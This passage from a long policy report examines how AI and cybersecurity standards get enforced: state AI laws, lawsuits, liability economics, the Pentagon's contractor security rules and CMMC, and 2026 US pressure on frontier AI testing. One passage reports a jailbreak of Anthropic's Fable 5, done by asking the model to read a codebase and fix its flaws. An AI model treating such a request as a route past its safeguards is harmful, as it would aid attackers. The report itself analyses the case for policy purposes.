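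Texas included a narrower defence in an AI law that took effect in January 2026. The law bans certain deliberate misuses of AI, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can escape liability if it substantially complies with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or a similar one. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing AI risks. The defence applies only to cases under that law, so it would not protect a company from an injured user who sued for negligence.

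Colorado's 2024 AI law required firms to take reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. A firm had a defence if it followed a recognised risk management framework and took steps to find and correct violations, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024). Firms could also demonstrate reasonable care through a programme consistent with NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state has since replaced the law and did not keep the defence.

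In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Member Comparison Final CAIA Revisions* (2026) lists the defences and the presumption of reasonable care among the parts that legislators removed. Legislators also added a 60-day period for firms to correct violations. The original law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, so no company could use its defences before they were removed.

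Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* argues that the loss matters less than it seems. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and mainly requires firms to notify consumers and offer human review, which are easier to verify. The law firm thinks many companies had already adopted procedures to prepare for the old law and must now decide whether to keep them. If most drop them, that would suggest that adoption depended on the law.

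Connecticut chose a weaker incentive in 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that courts there may treat testing for bias as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination cases, but that employers can't use an automated system's role in the decision as a defense.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

Where no such defence applies, AI standards are ordinary evidence in a lawsuit, and they may carry less weight than older standards. Standards usually become important in court after an industry has learned from years of accidents which precautions work. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 appeared before the AI industry had most of that experience. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to use AI standards to inform expert testimony or to show that a precaution was feasible, but seldom to decide a case.

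In early AI cases, victims commonly argue that the company was negligent to release a product without some safeguard, and the company replies that no accepted standard required it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court rejected much the same excuse from a tug owner whose boats lacked working radios, so the reply can't win a negligence case by itself. It may still persuade a jury, particularly if nobody knew whether the safeguard would work.

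When Tesla was sued over a fatal crash, it wanted to use the standard SAE J3016 to show that its system required the driver's full attention. The standard, from a body of automotive engineers, classifies driving systems by how much they automate. The victims' lawyers tried to keep it out of the trial. The judge allowed it, but in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. J3016 defines levels of automation and does not test whether a car is safe, so it could support Tesla's account of what drivers should do without proving that the design or the marketing was reasonable.

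Two suits against OpenAI that became public in June 2026 concern ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general alleges that the company launched it deceptively and ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose allege that one of OpenAI's models was defective and that the company was negligent. As Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) summarizes them, neither suit depends on a breach of an industry standard. But the parents also want the court to halt OpenAI's health product until an independent third party has evaluated it, which would make an outside assessment a legal requirement for that product.

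A company's own safety framework could also become evidence. Hurwitz and Lu include internal policies among the standards that appear in these cases. If a company promises a specific test and skips it, an injured person can cite the broken promise as evidence of carelessness, and a state can allege deception. California can also fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, and false claims about security can cost a defence contractor large sums. This should make companies keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Fear of lawsuits may be one reason so many frameworks use phrases like "may consider".

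### Insurance and very large harms

Insurers could enforce AI standards by charging more to companies that ignore them, or by refusing to cover them. In older industries, standards often became conditions of insurance once the technology had matured. Hurwitz and Lu find no mature group of insurers or certifiers for AI. To decide how much to discount premiums for following a standard, an insurer needs claims records from firms that follow it and firms that do not, and few such records exist because AI is so new. AI developers therefore don't yet face a settled list of safety requirements from insurers.

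Liability also tends to deter too little when the possible harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a risk of one in 1,000 each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $50 million a year. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the company only $25 million, so a company that cared only about its own losses would not pay for it.

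The incentive is weaker still if victims can't trace the harm. If criminals used several chatbots and some textbooks to plan an attack, it could be very hard to prove that one company's model made the difference. If victims had a one-in-five chance of proving it, the same precaution would save the company only $5 million. Courts also can't rule on a missing precaution until there has been an accident, and because such accidents are rare, the first might be the worst.

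Supporters of liability reply that regulators and standards committees don't know which precautions AI needs either. Developers know their own systems best, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to look for dangers that no standard covers. They also can't remove that threat by rewriting their safety frameworks. Small accidents may come from the same weaknesses as large ones, so lawsuits over small accidents could force developers to fix them early. Some supporters would add punitive damages for accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, and would require developers to carry insurance so that victims could collect more than the company is worth.

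Courts could also apply strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove carelessness. They applied it to early aviation because people did not understand the risks well. Strict liability would remove arguments about whether a company had met the right standard, but the victim would still have to prove that the company's system caused the harm. Compulsory insurance would pay for large losses only up to the policy limit, and no insurer is likely to offer a trillion dollars of coverage.

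The early history of X-rays gives these supporters some encouragement. Doctors were cautious about X-rays after their discovery in 1895, but courts soon accepted the pictures as evidence in malpractice cases. Surgeons were then advised to take them in difficult cases, if only for their own protection, and the practice became standard without a law requiring it. However, badly set bones are common and easy to trace to a surgeon, and the damages are small enough for the surgeon or an insurer to pay. Injuries from chatbots and self-driving cars resemble such cases more than an AI-assisted pandemic would, so liability will probably enforce standards for everyday AI products better than standards for the extreme risks that frontier safety frameworks cover.

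## Cybersecurity standards in US defence contracts

A large customer can demand precautions before it signs a contract, whereas a lawsuit usually comes after an injury. The US defence department buys from about 200,000 private companies. Since 2016 its contracts have required suppliers that hold sensitive information to follow a cybersecurity standard that would otherwise be voluntary for them. The department mostly relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied, so the results show what a powerful buyer achieves with very little inspection.

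### How guidance became a contract term

The standard is NIST Special Publication 800-171, which lists 110 security requirements in 14 categories, such as access control, staff training and incident response. It covers "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but which federal rules require holders to protect. Technical data with a military use is a typical example. NIST has no authority over private firms, so a machine shop with no government customers can ignore the document.

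DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the defence department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules, requires contractors that keep controlled information on their own systems to implement the NIST requirements. The department has had to put the clause in all contracts and grants since October 2016, according to *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a report by its internal watchdog, the DoD Office of Inspector General. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Main contractors must also pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the information.

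A company bidding for a defence contract has to attest that it complies, or will comply, with the NIST standard, and it needs permission from the Defense Department's chief information officer to deviate. No law requires a company to bid, but once it signs a contract, the government can enforce the standard as it would a delivery date.

A contractor could comply with the clause by implementing the 110 requirements or just by developing a plan to implement them.

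### How the score works

A rule that took effect on 30 November 2020 required contracting officers to verify that suppliers had assessed themselves, but only for new or extended contracts. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not implemented, depending on how much harm the gap could do. The lowest possible score is −203. The supplier enters its score in a government database, the Supplier Performance Risk System.

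Consider an imaginary maker of aircraft parts that has not implemented 19 of the requirements:

| Points lost for each gap | Number of gaps | Total lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| **All gaps** | **19** | **59** |

The firm's score is 110 − 59, or 51. It meets 83% of the requirements but gets less than half the maximum score because many of its gaps are serious. Another firm could score 51 with only 13 gaps, if 11 of them each lost it five points.

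A plan to close a gap generally earns no points, so this supplier could have plans to close all 19 gaps, satisfy the clause and still score 51. The 2020 rule required a current score but set no minimum, so in principle a supplier could report a very low score and keep its contracts. Falsely reporting a score of 110 would be illegal.

### What the auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) checked suppliers' networks against their security promises. The auditors selected 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the company held no controlled information on its own systems. They assessed the other nine, along with a tenth company from an earlier audit.

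The auditors found deficiencies at all nine companies, including weak passwords, known vulnerabilities left unfixed, and poorly protected data on removable devices such as USB sticks. The nine were not a statistical sample, so the findings can't be used to estimate how many of the other 12,000 contractors had similar problems.

The findings about the department itself are easier to generalise, because they concern its procedures. Contracting offices had no process for checking a supplier's network before awarding a contract. They didn't always know which contracts involved controlled information, and they often failed to mark it, so a supplier might have promised to protect information that nobody had identified.

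The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered ten academic and research contractors. Five did not use automated controls on removable media. Four did not enforce multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) or strong passwords, and four left inactive accounts open. Three were slow to find and fix vulnerabilities, and one had no plan for responding to an attack. At least half met each of these requirements, so the contractors had done a good deal of what they promised. Ten research contractors are too few for a reliable rate, and manufacturers may well differ.

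Contracting officers had again not verified compliance. The auditors recommended that the officers use their existing powers to assess suppliers with older contracts, but the department's head of contracting policy disagreed, citing the administrative and financial burden.

The watchdog's special report of 2023 combined five audits, which covered 29 contractors, with its work on five fraud investigations. The commonest weaknesses were basic ones:

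| Weakness | Audits that found it (of 5) | Investigations that found it (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to find or fix vulnerabilities | 4 | 5 |
| No multifactor authentication or strong passwords | 4 | 2 |
| No regular review of system and user activity | 3 | 4 |
| Poor physical security | 3 | 4 |
| Inactive accounts left open | 1 | 3 |

These counts are not failure rates either, because an audit of ten companies counts once no matter how many of them had the weakness, and the investigators chose their five companies because they suspected fraud. The five audits led to 116 recommendations to contracting officers. In October 2023, 24 of these were still open, some after four years.

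### The penalty for a false score

A supplier that lies about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment liable to the government. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim as of 2023. If a supplier's false attestation cost the government $1 million, and each of the supplier's 40 invoices counted as a false claim, the supplier could owe $3 million in damages and almost $1.1 million in penalties.

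The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. This matters for cybersecurity because a company's own technical staff often know that its score is wrong. In October 2021 the Justice Department started a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative to bring more of these cases. The rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity.

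The Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025. According to the Justice Department, the company had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

MORSECORP would have been much safer reporting a score of −142, because the False Claims Act penalises knowingly false claims, not weak security itself. The Act therefore gives suppliers a stronger reason to report their security accurately than to improve it.

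Even the incentive to be accurate is small if cases are rare. If 100 suppliers a year each paid $4.6 million, the average across 200,000 companies would be $2,300 a year. Contractors in a 2026 survey reported spending an average of $155,204 a year on cybersecurity. The true number of cases is probably far lower. The inspector general's office had assisted with only five investigations by October 2023, although the Justice Department may have run others without it.

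Suppliers seem more worried than this arithmetic justifies. In July 2026 Kiteworks, which sells compliance technology, surveyed 273 defence contractors. It found that 84% were concerned about liability under the Act for an inaccurate score, and 92% said they had already involved legal or compliance reviewers (MeriTalk, 2026). Captains in the whale zones likewise slowed down more than the small average fine would explain. The risk also varies between companies, and one that has just dismissed its security manager has more reason to worry than most.

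### From self-assessment to outside assessors

In December 2019 Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework for its suppliers' cybersecurity. The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020, partly in response to the 2019 audit. Suppliers complained that it was complex and expensive, especially the small businesses that make up about three quarters of them, and the department announced a simpler version in 2021. That version has three levels:

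| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who assesses the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 in NIST SP 800-171 | The supplier or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Controlled information that is especially critical | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years, after the supplier has passed Level 2 |

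CMMC was meant to check that suppliers had met existing security requirements, and for most it added no new ones. At Level 2, suppliers must also affirm every year that they meet the 110 requirements, so they can no longer safely rely on a plan and a score of 51.

The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside assessments at Level 2 were to become a general requirement a year later. It was doubtful whether there would be enough assessors, as there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. If only a tenth of the department's 200,000 suppliers needed an outside assessment every three years, each firm would have to do about 72 a year.

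GAO found that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials replied that they could waive the assessments where necessary. GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme, whose purpose was verification.

There were also problems with how assessors got their authorisation. The department had given this job to a private body, the Cyber AB, under a contract that paid it nothing. Candidate firms had to meet 12 requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined 11 firms, out of 48 that held authorisation in September 2023 according to ExecutiveGov. All 11 had met ten of the requirements, but the Cyber AB had been careless about the other two:

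- It had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file for two firms.
- It had not verified that the quality control leads of four firms held the right certificate.
- It had not adequately checked that any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead on staff or under contract.

The audit found that the department had no process for checking the body that checked the assessors, and five of the auditors' ten recommendations were unresolved when they published. It does not show that any assessor was incompetent or passed a supplier that should have failed. The Reuters commentary *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) warned that relying on a badly vetted assessor could itself expose a contractor to liability under the False Claims Act.

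### Scores rise and confidence falls

Suppliers reported much better scores as outside assessment approached. Merrill Research surveys defence contractors every year for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services to them. The 2026 survey covered 302 contractors, and MeriTalk (2026) gives these averages:

| Year | Average self-reported score | Extremely or very confident that the score is accurate |
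|---|---|---|
| 2022 | −25 | Not given |
| 2023 | −15 | Not given |
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | +33 | 89% |
| 2026 | +51 | 65% |

The score rose by 63 points in two years, after rising by 13 in the previous two. The department issued its final CMMC rules in October 2024 and September 2025, so the prospect of inspection is a plausible cause. Suppliers may have installed better controls, or may have reported higher numbers because they expected customers to ask for their scores. Either explanation fits the survey results, since nobody inspected the respondents' networks. Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, and the rest may well have weaker security.

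The fall in confidence could be a good sign, if companies preparing for an assessor checked their controls more closely and found that the requirements were stricter than they had thought. It could also mean that some companies reported scores they did not believe. Both explanations are consistent with the finding that only 1% considered themselves completely ready for certification.

Among contractors that had already gone through an outside assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt. These were presumably some of the keenest suppliers, and nearly all had paid a service provider or adviser to help them prepare, but over a third still did not report passing the first time. This is the best evidence in the survey that an outside assessment finds problems a company has missed.

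Contractors were far more confident in the Kiteworks survey two months later, in which 96% believed their score would hold up under review, although only 60% had a current score on file. The two surveys asked different questions, and "confident" is a lower bar than "very confident", so their results do not necessarily conflict. But 80% of the companies with the weakest compliance, by Kiteworks' own measure, were also confident, so a buyer can evidently learn very little from a supplier's confidence.

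CyberSheath and Kiteworks both gain if contractors worry about compliance, and neither company's survey is a substitute for an audit. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports that 90% of respondents favoured mandatory minimum standards, even though 52% feared losing contracts through non-compliance. That support is consistent with the economics of costly standards, since a company that pays for good security has an interest in making its competitors pay as well.

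### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended the second phase, four months before it was due to begin. It kept self-assessment but dropped the planned requirement for third-party certification, as Wakeman reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). Purchasing officials may still demand self-assessments at Level 1 or 2, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The 2016 clause and the False Claims Act also still apply. In the Kiteworks survey, 48% of suppliers did not know that the self-assessment duties remained in force.

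The department's main reason for the suspension was cost. It cited estimates from the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it may assess itself. If these estimates describe similar companies, the suspension would save an honest supplier about a third of the cost. A supplier could save much more by neglecting the controls, and the outside assessor was supposed to catch such neglect.

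Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also argued that the programme measured the wrong thing, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). An assessment records a supplier's defences on one day, but attackers keep changing their methods. CMMC also concentrated on protecting data and neglected the machinery on production lines, where an attack could stop a supplier from delivering anything.

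Her point about production lines is a good reason to widen the standard. Her point about timing is a weaker argument for the suspension, because a self-assessment also covers only one moment and is less impartial. The department says it wants continuous monitoring, which could be better than a visit every three years, but it suspended the visits before it had a replacement. It still carries out some assessments itself.

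In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, who previously held Davies's post, opposed any loosening of the standard. Assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that suppliers were following federal policy, and Davies conceded that this was "something that we need to resolve". The Cyber AB, which would lose much of its purpose if outside assessments ended, called the programme's market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy". The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said that over half supported the pause. This is unsurprising, since many responses came from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments.

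In late October the task force running the review outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The original start date of 10 November has passed, and the requirement for outside certification apparently remains suspended.

The auditors found in 2019 that suppliers did not know what they had to protect. A federal purchasing rule proposed in July may help solve this. It would require agencies to fill in a standard form for each purchase they expect to involve controlled information, and to attach it to the contract (Mayer Brown, 2026).

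### What a buyer can and cannot enforce

Purchasing is a quick way to spread a standard. The department did not need a new law for each industry, and its clause applied to subcontractors the department had never dealt with. Such a clause raises L in the earlier inequality, because a firm that refuses it loses the contract.

Without inspection, though, a firm loses the contract only if it refuses to sign. If it signs and then does only half the work, it faces no penalty unless someone finds out. The defence department got near-universal adoption this way, but the audits suggest that conformity was patchy. Contractors had generally done some of the work, so the clause may have had an effect, but there is no comparison with similar firms outside defence to show how large it was.

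The evidence for inspection is limited. Reported scores rose when suppliers expected outside assessors, and many well-prepared companies failed at the first attempt. But the department suspended the requirement before it could apply generally, so nobody knows whether it would have reduced thefts of military information. Contractors reported 248 incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, but such counts would not settle the question, because better security could raise them at first by helping companies notice intrusions.

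The defence department wants secure suppliers, but as a buyer it also wants cheap weapons, quick delivery and several bidders for each contract, and a demanding standard can drive small firms away. Its officials could waive CMMC assessments that threatened competition or delayed an important capability. In July they suspended a whole phase of CMMC by memorandum. A regulator can also relax its requirements, but it does not usually depend on the companies it regulates for its own equipment.

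Writing a standard into contracts can also delay the switch to a newer version. NIST published a new version of SP 800-171 in May 2024, and two years later the department was still enforcing the 2020 version. Officials at the Cyber AB told GAO that updating the training and examinations for assessors could take up to a year after new rules were final.

The threat of losing a contract is also weaker for suppliers that need the work less. A firm that makes only missile parts has little choice but to comply, while a software company with thousands of commercial customers can decline the work. Federal purchase terms for AI have the same limitation.

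## US government pressure on frontier AI testing

The US government can also influence AI companies without buying anything from them. No federal law requires a developer to let officials test a model before release, but leading developers have agreed to such tests since 2024. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models under a government directive, and OpenAI limited a launch at officials' request.

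### The testing agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a small body within NIST. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release, study their capabilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

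The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements, and the centre said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that are still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could test what the underlying model was able to do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

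NIST's announcement does not list the 40 evaluations or their results. It also mentions no result that would block a release and no penalty for withholding a model. A company can therefore keep its side of the agreement just by granting access, which takes some staff time and carries a small risk of leaks. In return, it gets free testing by people who know things about weapons and cyberattacks that its own staff may not. For a large developer, the testing may well be worth the time and risk, which would explain why these companies signed without any visible threat.

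The centre is small for this job. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It now has its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

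### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave only a handful of partners access. In response, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told several agencies to create a classified benchmark for the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave the agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

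The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to selected organisations, and the public may have to wait longer. The period was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered for being unusually good at helping someone make a biological weapon.

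Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement through the order anyway, because the order relies on no statute that would allow it, and courts would quickly have stopped the attempt.

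On paper, the order changed little. The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* points out that early access and cooperation on cyber risks "were happening anyway". The order mainly added a possible 30-day wait and a role for officials in choosing who gets a model first.

### Two models withdrawn and a third delayed

Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter containing a directive under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic had to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company shut both models down for all customers that day, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying.

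The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It also said that in the weeks before launch, it had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms.

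This account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in making the danger look small. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but outsiders could not examine the evidence behind the letter. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. The announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives no reason for the change.

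OpenAI had planned to open its new GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI also said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

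OpenAI delayed because officials asked, and it said publicly what it would otherwise have done, so the effect of voluntary compliance is clearer here than in most cases. It is much harder to tell whether the delay made anyone safer, since neither OpenAI nor the government has described what the extra 12 days achieved.

In July, US officials began to dictate who got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most powerful models, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The companies had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not give approvals for private companies' releases.

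### How a threat under another law works

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

Conner calls the June directive a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create licensing. The directive contradicts the spirit of that promise more than its wording. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves all the powers agencies already have under other laws, including export control law. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue to hold officials to the 30-day limit.

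The government does not need to write a penalty into the voluntary framework if it can impose a larger one under a different law, such as export controls, and it does not have to mention that law to influence developers. Suppose that waiting 30 days costs a developer $200 million in lost sales and that a forced withdrawal would cost it $2 billion. If the developer thinks the chance of a withdrawal is 20% if it skips the government's review and 5% if it takes part, then taking part saves it $300 million on average. This is more than the delay costs, so it submits the model.

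The threat works only if cooperating makes a company less likely to have to withdraw a model. If taking part reduced the chance of a withdrawal only from 20% to 15%, it would save an expected $100 million, and the developer would do better to skip the review. The first use of the threat gave companies little reason to cooperate, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch and still had to withdraw it. Conner writes that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but he names no request about Fable that Anthropic refused, and the voluntary framework did not exist until August.

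OpenAI evidently still thought cooperating was wise. It may have feared receiving its own export control letter, though it also sells to the defence department and had other reasons to stay on good terms with the administration. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives considered it risky to bypass the review, particularly if a safety concern emerged after release. A law-firm note, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, likewise predicted that participation would be close to mandatory, because a company that stayed out could face security scrutiny and reputational damage.

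The government may not need to make a formal threat. Before it turned to export controls, the White House intervened over the original Mythos with only an informal request. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The government's leverage was that its already poor relationship with the company could get worse.

### Speed and flexibility

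Informal pressure is fast. The administration finished its framework about two months after the order, and the export control letter took effect within hours. By comparison, the defence department spent more than six years on its supplier cybersecurity programme without making outside assessments a general requirement. A model can go from unknown to widely used in a few weeks, so a process that takes years would miss several generations of models.

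The NSA can easily revise its benchmark as models improve, whereas a statutory threshold stays the same until legislators change it. NIST says it drafted its testing agreements to be flexible enough to respond to rapid advances. The NSA also has good reason to keep some of the benchmark secret, because publishing a test of hacking skill could help attackers and let developers train their models to do badly on it.

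*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order could help a future mandatory system, which would need a way to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The order sets out to build such a test, so regulators could start with a working one if Congress later passes a law.

Several critics of the June directive agree that the government needs some power to stop a release, so the disagreement is mostly about procedure. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review, and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

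The argument for procedure is strong because acting quickly makes mistakes more likely. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a model for almost three weeks over something that rival models could also do. Requiring the government to state its evidence in writing would have delayed the suspension a little, but it would have let the company respond. The rule could still allow an immediate suspension in an emergency, with the explanation due a few days later.

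### A framework nobody can read

The White House said on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Officials discussed the framework the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public and much of the industry still did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it set or who the trusted partners were.

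The White House's AI testing framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. But in November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

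The framework is unpublished, so it isn't strictly a voluntary standard, and it is almost impossible to measure whether companies follow it. An outsider can see that a company has released a model, but not whether the model was covered, whether officials had their 30 days or what they found. The White House commitments of 2023 were public, so researchers could at least compare companies' documents with them.

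Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain could lose the early access it had to Fable, and could no longer independently check US officials' conclusions. That would be a considerable loss, because the British institute has about eight times the budget of the American one.

### Who is covered and who decides

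The framework treats similar risks differently. Ramkumar reports that it exempts open-weight models from US companies, including Nvidia's, and covers only closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, might not. Exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier makes sense. The exemption for open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, since nobody can recall a downloaded copy. The White House wanted to improve safety without slowing innovation, and here it apparently gave innovation more weight.

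The government may also treat individual companies differently. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was less worried about Fable than it claimed and wanted to hurt a company it had been feuding with for almost a year. The feud makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks. Without published criteria, neither a company in Anthropic's position nor an honest official can show whether the company was singled out.

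Officials who control releases can also ask for other things. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, at first perhaps for the public good and later to restrict speech. Conner imagines only one political party's national committee becoming a trusted partner before an election. Neither cites an actual case, but one would be hard to find because the list of partners is secret.

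Much also depends on who is in charge. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). An official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics fear the centre's findings could now be softened to please the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

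The next Congress may make companies more cautious about voluntary commitments, since a promise made to satisfy one set of officials can be used as evidence by another. After the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised companies to expect more investigations, to "think carefully before making voluntary commitments", and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

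### What federal agencies require when they buy AI

The government's terms for buying AI mostly have aims other than preventing catastrophic harm. On 23 July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan and three executive orders (*White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders*, 2025). One of the orders, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the language models that agencies buy to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral rather than favour what it calls "ideological dogmas", such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

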